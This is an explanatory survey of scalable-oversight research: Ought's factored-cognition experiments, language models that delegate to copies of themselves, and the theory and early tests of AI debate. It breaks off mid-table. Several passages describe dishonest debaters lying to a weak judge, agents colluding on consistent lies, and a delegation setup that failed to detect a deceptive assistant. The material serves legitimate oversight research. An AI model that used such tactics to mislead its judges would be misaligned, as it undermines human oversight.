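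The puzzles were unusually favorable to amplification because every chain of questions ended in a lookup that was always correct, and H's rules were sound. Someone estimating the cost of building a transit system has neither advantage. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments did not test whether people can break down interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way people would do it.

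### Programming in ten-minute turns

The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can divide the hard thinking in real tasks into small pieces, each of which a person can do without knowing what the whole task is. For example, someone might solve part of a physics problem without knowing that it concerned physics.

Ought's first large trial, a relay, ran from September to November 2018. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the amplification paper, had the original idea. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay* that 103 programmers volunteered to work on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both an insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes with the shared notes and code, then handed them to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

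In 48 hours of total work, the players started 40 problems and solved four. One attempt came within 0.00000001 of the right answer. The longest chain had 41 players and took almost seven hours of work. It failed at least partly because of a mistake in one line of code. Ten minutes was too short for any player to understand the program well enough to find the mistake.

One player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which did not require understanding the whole problem. The hypothesis predicts this, but someone first has to recognize that a prime test is needed.

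The four successes in 40 are weak evidence of what relays could achieve. The average problem received only about 72 minutes of work, which might not have been enough for one person. Ought (2018) noted that some players could not have solved the problems alone either, and that players had no way of knowing whether code left by strangers was sound. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. Players also saw everything their predecessors had left, so the relay was more a test of short working times than of splitting a problem into parts.

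### Reading questions and dishonest experts

Ought's other 2018 experiments were closer to amplification. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. A web application called Mosaic showed each person one small part of the work, usually for 90 seconds. They could answer the question or pass subquestions to others.

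Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" so far, but doubted that the sessions had reached the really hard part of the problem. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought planned to limit how much each person could read and write instead.

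In March 2019 the group switched from having people split up tasks to having them split up the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains the change. Splitting up any interesting task had produced enormous trees of subquestions. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, and if experts or AI systems can already give good answers, nobody needs to rebuild them from small pieces. An evaluation also provides a reward for training an AI system that cannot imitate people exactly.

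In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, much less than the length of the review. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to make the judge accept a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and neither expert could misquote the review. Each question started a smaller contest, in which a different judge had to decide which expert's reply was honest. That judge could ask questions too, and the process continued until a judge could decide without asking any.

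These trees grew too large as well. One ran for more than two months and included 42 subquestions and 195 pieces of work by 22 people, without reaching a decision. Ought then kept the contests finite by having the two experts agree on one branch to explore, with each conceding the rest. Participants did not develop good general strategies by playing, though Ought had hoped they would, and even careful people made mistakes that could give the dishonest expert a win. Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

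Ought also tried using GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to split questions automatically. A system built on it broke up questions such as which school attended by Ernest Rutherford was founded last, searched Google for the parts and combined the results, and it answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On numerical estimates, such as the number of cells in a tiny frog, the model's steps matched those of people 15% of the time. Ought called these results weak evidence that training language models to split questions might be promising.

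### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought simplified the task in its next experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by giving judges finished arguments instead of letting them ask questions. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then built an argument for it from smaller claims and quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step passed.

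Ought collected 2,722 judgments, and its main analysis covers 49 reviews. To combine several judges' estimates of one step, the researchers had to choose how much weight to give the most skeptical judges and how high an estimate had to be for a step to pass. They chose these settings separately for each kind of argument, so that at least 80% of the claims that passed were true. The results were as follows:

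| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, smaller claims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims that passed | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims that passed | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Correct verdicts | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Judges who saw the claim alone were guessing. The arguments helped, but rejecting every claim would have given about 51% correct verdicts. The difference between the last two columns is too small to show that the extra level of splitting helped, and some judges in the last column also had more text to read. The researchers chose the settings after seeing the data, and under other settings accuracy with the longest arguments fell from 67% to 59% or 55%. Judges shown the same step often disagreed widely.

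Some of the judges' mistakes came from relying on short quotations. They accepted a false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists, because the quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. A reader of the full review could tell, because one of them had finished college, but no short quotation made this clear. In other cases the judges overlooked a gap in the evidence, and the second expert could not point it out because there was no text to quote. Some true claims failed because a review can praise a film over two paragraphs without any one sentence saying that the film is good.

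Ought concluded that judging an argument step by step can separate some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was brittle even for arguments of a few steps. It hoped that larger trees, and rebuttals that could include new claims, would help. Ought's staff had written the claims and chosen ones that suited short arguments, so the results may not apply to other claims. On the forum LessWrong, where Evans had announced the experiment, a commenter later asked what had happened to the work and what this implied for alignment schemes that rely on factored cognition.

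### Language models that call copies of themselves

Ought used people because the AI systems of 2019 could not do open-ended reasoning. Language models now can, and researchers can run thousands of copies at once, so the hypothesis is much cheaper to test. Most of this work aims to improve performance rather than safety. The experiments below split tasks among copies of a model but do not train the model to give the team's answers directly, so they test amplification without distillation.

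Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, worked on inputs too long for a model to handle well. Their system stores the text outside the model, which writes small programs to inspect it, cut it up and send pieces to other copies. With one level of splitting, the copies only answer. With more levels, they can call further copies. The researchers tested GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the subquestions, and Qwen3-Coder, an open Chinese model. One test requires labeling nearly every line of a long list and adding up the results, and a harder version requires comparing nearly every pair of lines. Scores are out of 100:

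| | Model alone | Programs but no copies | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, every line | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, every pair | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, every line | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, every pair | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 improved with each added level, as amplification requires. But on pairs, more than half of the improvement came from letting the model write programs, before any copies were added. Qwen3-Coder did best with one level and got worse with more. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the programs it wrote, which also broke the work of the copies below it. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found a similar limit. One level helped on complex tasks but hurt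 on simple searches, and a second level severely reduced performance because the models kept making redundant calls. So the number of useful levels seems to depend on how reliably a model delegates.

Models also split tasks better when people tell them how. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7 alone, 50.6 when it could call copies of itself, and 65.6 when researchers also gave it hints on how to break the problems down. In mathematics, its score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 when it had to work out how to split the problems itself, but rose to 32.0 with the hints. These results support having a person coordinate the copies, as the scheme proposes, at least when the person knows a good way to split the task.

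A model can learn some of this skill. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger one splitting up unrelated tasks, and its median score rose by 28%. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) likewise found that untrained models are poor at dividing long texts. Running one of them on a test of 100 questions cost more than $300 because it created huge trees of helpers, and it still counted wrongly. Ought's participants also had trouble with trees that grew too large, but each of their subquestions took up a person's time.

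### A million steps without an error

The most extreme division of labor so far is on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model. Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, but nothing earlier. The system made every move correctly.

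Voting made this possible. For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p, wrong calls all give the same wrong answer, and k is the required lead, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

A model that errs once in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion and raises the chance of a perfect run to about 99.9%. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but Meyerson and colleagues found more shared mistakes than chance would produce. They reduced the number of shared mistakes by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, which often came from confused reasoning. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

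This is good evidence that errors need not accumulate over a long chain of small steps, which was one of Yudkowsky's worries. But the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into moves, so the result is not evidence that anyone can find the steps. A few lines of ordinary code also solve the same puzzle. Voting works only if the right answer to each step is the most common one, a condition that Ought's judges often failed to meet on film reviews.

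### What gets lost between the parts

Splitting a task works less well when nobody knows in advance which pieces of information matter. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave groups of models a decision to make, such as where to evacuate a town. All members knew certain facts that pointed to a wrong choice. Each also had facts of its own, and the right choice became clear only when the group combined these. Across 15 models and 65 such tasks, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single model with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Larger groups did worse. Human groups had the same trouble on three of the tasks. They chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

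The models could use a fact once it came up, but they seldom requested information from each other. A simple set of rules for sharing information improved the results substantially. In amplification, a coordinator asks the questions, so this should be less of a problem, provided the coordinator can tell what to ask about.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gains come from splitting the task at all. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one model with five kinds of teams on questions that require several facts, allowing the single model and each team the same amount of reasoning text. The single model did as well or better, unless something interfered with its use of the material it was given. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes the theory on each side. A helper's summary cannot contain more information than the text it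 summarizes, which favors one model that sees everything. But another proof shows that a team's advantage grows with the number of steps in a task. The paper weighs the mistakes a model makes as its working text gets longer against the information lost at each handoff, and uses measurements of both to predict how long a task must be before splitting it gives better results.

Amplification can work even if a team of copies is less efficient than one copy working alone. But if one copy does just as well by thinking longer, developers could get better training answers without splitting up the task, and the main remaining reason to split it would be that people can check small steps more easily than a long train of thought.

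That reason is weaker if the purpose of the check gets lost when the work is split up. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks revealed what a conversation was about, but no one checked whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. In Zhu's example of the agents who counted every YouTube view three times, each agent likewise did its part but none was responsible for the overall aim.

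*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) doubts that splitting tasks is enough for open-ended research, because the smaller tasks still require judgment and existing methods cannot combine answers that are uncertain and depend on one another. Ought's tests with film reviews had both problems on a small scale. Judges disagreed about individual steps, and the rule for combining their verdicts treated each step as either passing or failing, so an argument with several doubtful steps could pass as easily as one with none.

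## Debate: the game and the case for a weak judge

In amplification, a person has to think of the right subquestions, and Ought's participants often found this hard. Debate gives that job to AI systems. Two systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded for winning, which gives it a reason to look for the weakest point in the other's case. The judge may know far less than either system.

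### From explanations to a game

Debate grew out of work on amplification, but Geoffrey Irving also credited AlphaGo in the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He had worried that splitting up every question would waste so much computation that safe systems could not keep up with unsafe ones.

Irving had also been thinking about answers that people cannot judge. Developers could train a second module to explain the answers, but people might not understand the explanations either, so they would need a third module to explain the explanations, and so on with no clear end. For a long time this struck him as ridiculous. AlphaGo changed his mind because it used search during training and played a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss, extremely well. If the second module looks for flaws in the answer, and the third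 looks for flaws in the second's criticism, the modules are also opponents in a zero-sum game.

### The rules and the central claim

The simplest version of debate has five rules:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states its answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent wins.
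5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximize its chance of winning.

The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as to choose the agent that said the most useful true thing. The agents can be two copies of one model, so developers can train them by self-play. People will not have time to judge every debate, but a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts and decide most debates for them. After training, a user can stop at rule 2 and take the answer, because the agent has learned to give answers it could defend.

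The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and agents that learn to win will learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues regarded whether the claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. They hoped that self-play would find the honest strategy and stay close to it, and that the resulting agents would be about as capable as agents trained with no safety measures.

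Irving and colleagues discuss the worry that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible could be dangerous. One of their replies is that the rules do not force either agent to lie. Unlike a trial lawyer, who has to argue for the client, a debating agent picks its own answer, and both agents may pick the true one. They also considered rewarding both agents whenever both were honest, but decided that this would make things worse. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the agents could cooperate on a consistent set of lies, and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

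An agent can win by refuting just one of its opponent's points, whereas a team in competitive debating loses credit for every argument it leaves unanswered. Judges may find this difference unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one misleading point, and Alice exposes the misleading one, the judge should rule against Bob but may still believe the moving one. The rule also needs care when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence. The agents can then state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the agent who presented it overstated it.

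### One line of argument for a whole tree

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. If the judge could reliably compare any two places, the debate could end after these two answers. Alice would have to name the best place in the world, because otherwise Bob would name a better one and win.

Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then says the traveler can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent gives up because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence isn't enough to end the debate, since the judge might have felt sure of Bali after two statements and of Alaska after three.

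A full answer to the question would cover much more, such as the beaches in Bali, the weather in Alaska in summer, and Hawaii. All the possible statements and replies form a tree. With ten sensible replies at every turn, six turns would allow a million debates. The judge sees only one of them, but that one is evidence about the rest because each agent chose the strongest statement it could find. If Alice had known a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. When the passport objection fails, the judge can therefore assume her other objections would have failed too.

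This works only if the agents have to stick to their answers. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii on her second turn, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

By the same reasoning, an amateur can compare two professional Go players. The amateur cannot evaluate their moves but can count the score at the end of a game, and the winner is probably the better player.

A short debate can also settle which of two very long answers is better. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that two agents might each write a book of a few hundred pages and then debate which is better. If one book contains a subtle malicious argument, the other agent can point to that passage, and the judge only has to read a page or two. This works only if the agents can't misquote the books, just as a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody shows the coin.

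### Complexity classes and the judge

Irving and colleagues argued for a weak judge by analogy with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time or memory a computer needs grows with the length of the question. The theory treats a computation as feasible if its resource use is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question of length 100, the third power of the length is a million, while an exponential such as 2 to the power of the length is about 10³⁰.

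Four classes matter here:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, such as whether a list is in order.
- NP contains the problems in which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one may take much longer, as with a Sudoku.
- The polynomial hierarchy extends NP to problems with a fixed number of moves and replies. At its second level, for instance, a program checks whether there is a proposal that survives every possible objection.
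- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is an example.

To connect these classes with debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, H, and let the agents have unlimited computing power. Alice argues that the answer to a question q is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. What the judge can decide then depends on how many statements the agents make:

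| Statements | The answer is yes if | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts q | P | Supervised learning |
| One | Alice has a statement that makes H accept | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | Alice has a statement that makes H accept whatever Bob replies | Second level of the hierarchy | Games with two rounds |
| A fixed number, n | Alice can make H accept whatever Bob says at his turns | Level n of the hierarchy | Games with n rounds |
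| A number that grows polynomially with q | The same | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

The first two rows correspond to the older methods of training from human judgment, and debate adds the remaining rows. In the first row, a person who labels photographs answers questions directly. In the second, a person who compares backflips checks solutions that somebody else found.

The size of the gain depends on the assumption that P and NP are different, which was still unproven in late November 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe they are different. If they were the same, the whole hierarchy would collapse into P, and the judge would in principle not need any debate with a fixed number of statements.

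### Why debate reaches PSPACE

The paper's main theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. Irving and colleagues prove it in two sentences from the textbook result that every PSPACE problem has the form in the last row of the table. The textbook result can itself be explained as a debate.

Take a program that answers a yes-or-no question with S bits of memory, counting everything it keeps track of as memory. S bits can be in only 2ˢ different states. If the program ran for longer than that, it would return to an earlier state and go around in a circle forever, so a program that finishes must do so within 2ˢ steps. For S = 100 that is still far too many steps for anyone to watch. Alice says that the program answers yes, Bob says that it answers no, and they proceed as follows:

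1. Alice writes down the state in which the program supposedly ends after 2ˢ steps, with the answer yes. (A program that finishes early just stays in its last state.)
2. Alice writes down the state that the program supposedly reaches halfway.
3. Bob says which half of the run is false, either from the start to the midpoint or from the midpoint to the end.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on the half that Bob chose, until it is a single step long.
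5. The judge runs that one step and sees whether it leads where Alice claimed.

If the program answers yes, Alice can give the true state every time. Her claims about both halves are then true at every stage, so she wins whichever half Bob picks. If the program answers no, her claim about the whole run is false. Two true halves would make that claim true, so at least one half is false whatever midpoint she gives. Bob can pick a false half at every stage, so the final step is false and he wins. Whoever is right has a winning strategy, so optimal play gives the correct answer.

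The debate takes only S halvings, or 100 for a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and the judge checks one step, which proves the theorem. Debates of this kind also cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a program could search the tree of possible debates one line at a time, reusing the same memory for each.

### Counting the primes below 16

The paper's worked example is counting prime numbers. The six primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers have to add up to seven. Bob picks the half with the false count, and Alice has to split that half.

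| Halving | Alice's claim for the lower half | Alice's claim for the upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 7: four primes (true) | 8 to 15: three primes (really two) | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 8 to 11: one prime (true) | 12 to 15: two primes (really one) | 12 to 15 |
| 3 | 12 and 13: one prime (true) | 14 and 15: one prime (really none) | 14 and 15 |
| 4 | 14: not a prime (true) | 15: a prime (false) | 15 |

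After four halvings, Alice has to maintain that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have counted a different non-prime as prime, but her total required her to count at least one. If she had said there were six primes and split the range truthfully, Bob would have had no winning reply.

The judge only had to add small numbers and test one number for primality. Counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 halvings, whereas the best algorithm Irving and colleagues knew of would need roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, about a quadrillion. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the whole polynomial hierarchy reduces to counting things that are each easy to check. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time program can solve all such counting problems.

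The judge does not have to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that if debate can efficiently decide a problem, the judge needs to read only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of bits. Alice also writes out the reasoning the judge would have gone through, Bob points to one supposed error in it, and the judge reads only that part.

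### What the theorem assumes

The theorem counters the objection that nobody could, even in principle, supervise a system much more capable than themselves. It is much weaker evidence about real debates, because it assumes a judge who makes no mistakes, debaters with unlimited computing power, and optimal play. Irving and colleagues concede all of this. They call the argument an analogy, and they did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

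A single mistake by the judge can ruin the result. Suppose the judge in the example wrongly believes 9 is prime. Alice can then claim that there are seven primes and count 9 as the extra one. Bob's best option is to trace the error to 9, but there the judge rules in Alice's favor. Being right about the other 15 numbers doesn't help the judge, because Alice chooses where to put the lie. A vote among several judges would help with random slips, but not with biases that most people share.

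The assumption of unlimited computing power matters because Bob has to know which half is false. He can count the primes below 16 himself, but for the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ he would need about as much computation as it takes to answer the original question. Irving gave another example in his 2019 interview. If Alice says that there are no black swans, Bob can refute her by pointing to one, but if only one exists and he is too weak to find it, Alice wins with a falsehood. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the other cannot refute. Using two copies of one model solves this problem, but both copies may be too weak to find the swan. In later experiments, people also found dishonest arguments so complicated that neither debater could locate the error.

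Training never achieves optimal play. Irving and colleagues hoped that near-optimal debaters would sometimes miss an argument but would not set out to mislead, and they admitted that this hope was "far from a solid argument." A Go player who is behind often starts a risky fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. A debater who is behind might risk a misleading statement for the same reason. The judge could discourage this by giving scores instead of a win or loss, but scoring requires more from the judge.

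### Winning by admitting ignorance

Some questions are too hard for the agents or would take too long to debate. If every debate had to end with a definite answer, people could not tell the answers to these questions from reliable ones. Irving and colleagues therefore want the judge to reward an agent that says it does not know, as long as it can defend that claim.

In the vacation example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with any confidence. To beat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali and convince the judge that no advantage of Alaska offsets it. The same idea works in a formal game. Suppose the question is who wins from a certain position, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice says that 100 moves are too few to settle it. Bob then tries to win quickly while Alice tries to hold out. Bob refutes her claim if he wins within 100 moves;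 otherwise, it was justified.

The judge has to be neither too strict nor too lenient about claims of uncertainty. Debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can be certain of anything. People would notice that problem, but they might not notice an agent giving a confident answer when it should have admitted ignorance.

Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he would be satisfied if debate worked for a broad range of tasks and left the deepest ethical questions open for now. This assumes that people can safely postpone answering them, which he acknowledged was a strong assumption.

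### Unstable training, noise and cost

Irving and colleagues also worried that training might go in circles. Both agents might become honest and, with no more lies to expose, forget how to expose them. One agent could then start lying again and win for a while. A common remedy is to have each agent also play against earlier versions of its opponent, some of which still lie. The first version of AlphaGo trained this way, though later versions did not. Irving and colleagues did not guarantee that the remedy would work for debate, but they argued that every game learned by self-play has the same difficulty, so debate would benefit from any progress on it.

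The halving method does not solve the problem of noise. If the question is how an epidemic will develop, and chance affects every step of the simulation, Alice can choose chance events that make each step plausible by itself but the outcome extremely unlikely. Bob then has no false step to find. In theory the question could include a fixed list of random numbers, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real agents could learn to play such a game. Bob might sometimes be able to show that some overall quantity develops implausibly, or present an equally plausible simulation with a different outcome. But the second reply would also work against an honest Alice, and the paper leaves the problem open.

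Even simple statistics cause trouble. To debate the average height of all people by halving, the agents would need about 33 rounds to get from eight billion people down to one. In his interview, Irving suggested using chance to shorten the debate. Alice states an average, somebody picks a person at random, and Alice loses points equal to the square of the difference between her number and that person's height. If the true average is m and Alice says c, her expected loss is

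(c − m)² + the variance of people's heights.

She cannot affect the variance, so her best move is to state the true average. Irving was less sure how to handle a forecaster who has looked at years of weather data and just has a feeling that it will rain tomorrow.

The remaining worry is that agents that learn to debate use more computation than agents that learn only to answer, so developers might prefer a less safe method that uses less. Irving and colleagues offer three replies. First, direct training often needs an extra network too, which developers discard afterwards. Second, looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think, so strong systems might do it anyway. Third, answers that nobody can explain may be too dangerous to use, in which case it would be better to wait for a system that can defend its answers.

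The second reply has some support from later practice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions large-scale training for mathematics in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. The third reply works only if developers can wait, which Christiano had doubted in his exchange with Yudkowsky. Debate also needs human verdicts, unlike learning in a simulated world. A reward model reduces the number of verdicts needed, but Irving and colleagues thought that competing with pure simulation might still be difficult.

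### Doubly-efficient debate

Five years later, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), from Google DeepMind, dropped the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. It calls a debate doubly efficient if it requires little work from both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater should need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem directly, and should win even against a liar with unlimited computation. The number of human judgments should not grow with the length of the task.

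In the simplest protocol, Alice carries out a task of T steps and writes down every step. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Alice does the task once, and an honest Bob repeats it to look for errors, so each needs computation proportional to T log T. Bob and the judge can look up parts of what Alice wrote without reading the rest.

The method of halving a run works here too, and an honest debater again has to run the program only once. The computation is manageable mainly because Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider only programs that finish in polynomial time, while the 2018 theorem allowed programs that run for an exponential number of steps.

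They treat human judgment as a black box, which a program can query but not look inside. The debaters predict from their training what people would say, and only the judge asks actual people. The black box is also why the method needs two debaters. Computer scientists had long known that a single untrusted system can prove the answer to any PSPACE problem to a fast checker. But those proofs require an exact mathematical definition of the task, and the theorems behind them don't hold when the task includes questions to a black box. Competition between two debaters makes efficient checking possible again.

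Human judgments also vary, and the 2023 paper has a protocol for this. Its example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, which should leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. To leave out a study, Alice has to estimate how likely a person is to find a clear flaw in it. Suppose she says 75%. If Bob disagrees, he stops the debate and the judge asks a number of people about that study. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

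If Bob accepts the estimate, he and Alice decide at random how the review continues. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.3. Because 0.3 is below 0.75, the review continues as if a person had found a flaw. The result is random as long as one of them chose at random, so a dishonest Alice can no longer pick the chance events that suit her, which was the problem with noisy simulations in 2018.

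She could still skew every estimate by too little for anyone to detect, and over a long task these errors might add up to a wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by requiring that if every probability of a human judgment changes by at most ε, the probability of a final yes changes by less than K × ε, for some fixed number K. The judge then needs a number of human judgments proportional to K², regardless of T. A correct claim wins at least 60% of the time and an incorrect one at most 40%. People can widen this gap by repeating the debate and taking the majority result.

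K can be as large as T in the worst case, and the protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. Even with K fixed at 1, the published protocol has the judge sample the disputed human judgment about 20 million times. A tighter analysis might reduce this number, but the theorem describes how the required human effort grows and does not establish that the method would be practical.

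Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this kind of debate would suit legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so every passage has to be right, but experts cannot read thousands of long contracts to train a model. In a debate, they would read only a fixed number of sentences from each. Alice would have to write both the contract and a complete argument that it is correct, and people would have to be able to check that argument in full given enough time.

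That requirement excludes many of the problems that made the 2018 theorem impressive. A complete list of checks for the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, for example, would be too long for anyone to write. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call the requirement a significant sacrifice. A programming agent would have to document in advance why every part of its code works, whereas in the original game it would explain only the part that its opponent disputed. In their new protocol, Alice splits a claim into smaller ones, Bob estimates how likely each is to be true, and Alice chooses an estimate to contest. This restores the step-by-step narrowing of the original game, but Alice needs an argument that does not depend on tiny changes in the estimates.

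Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published studies on it are sound and support it, and Alice says two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those she listed as support. Bob can therefore check listed studies at random, without knowing where the errors are. Each check has at least a 25% chance of finding one, and 16 checks raise the chance to about 99%.

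If Alice says instead that 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him win by showing that her argument is this fragile. Honesty is then the best strategy for each debater on every individual question, whatever the other does. But Alice also loses when her fragile argument is correct, unless she can find a more robust one. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box.

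## Tests of debate: digit images and human debaters

The theoretical case for debate assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters who overlook nothing. In 2018, language models could not yet argue well enough for anyone to test AI debaters with human judges. OpenAI's researchers instead had software debate about images in front of a software judge, and had people debate in words in front of other people.

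### A debate over six pixels

Debate is supposed to work when the agents can think better than the judge. Few AI systems in 2018 could do that, so Irving and colleagues instead gave the agents more information than the judge. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small white-on-black images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge had to identify the digit from a few pixels that the debaters picked.

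The researchers trained the judge, a small neural network, before any debate took place. It received the position and brightness of six pixels from each image, chosen at random from those that were not black. They trained a second judge on four pixels. On new images with random pixels, the first judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time and the second 48.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers then froze both judges, because training them further during the debates would have required the right answers, which nobody can supply for the tasks debate is meant for.

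The researchers made one debater honest and the other a liar. In the full game agents choose their own answers, but assigning the roles let the researchers test directly whether the honest player wins. If the honest player beats every possible lie, an agent playing to win gains nothing by lying. The players took turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time until the judge had six, or four in the smaller game. They could not fake a pixel, but the liar could pick the most misleading ones. In one example from Irving and colleagues, the image shows a 5 and Alice claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would also have. Bob replies with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have nothing.

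The game had two versions. With precommitment, the liar had to name a false digit before the first pixel was revealed, and the judge compared its scores for only the two claimed digits. Without precommitment, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one.

Both players chose their pixels by tree search, as AlphaGo Zero chose its moves, but without a trained network to guide the search. Before each move, the search ran 10,000 rollouts, each of which continued the game to the end and used the judge to decide the winner. A typical digit has about 150 nonzero pixels, so there are roughly ten trillion ways to play six moves. The search could sample only a tiny fraction of them.

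The researchers searched for the best lie under precommitment by playing a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and giving the liar the win if any lie succeeded. This favored the liar somewhat, because the search is partly random and one of nine attempts may succeed by chance, so they averaged three runs for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest player's overall win rate falls from 88.9% to 87.7% with six pixels and from 85.2% to 83.8% with four.

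| Pixels | Who moves first | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest player wins, no precommitment | Honest player wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
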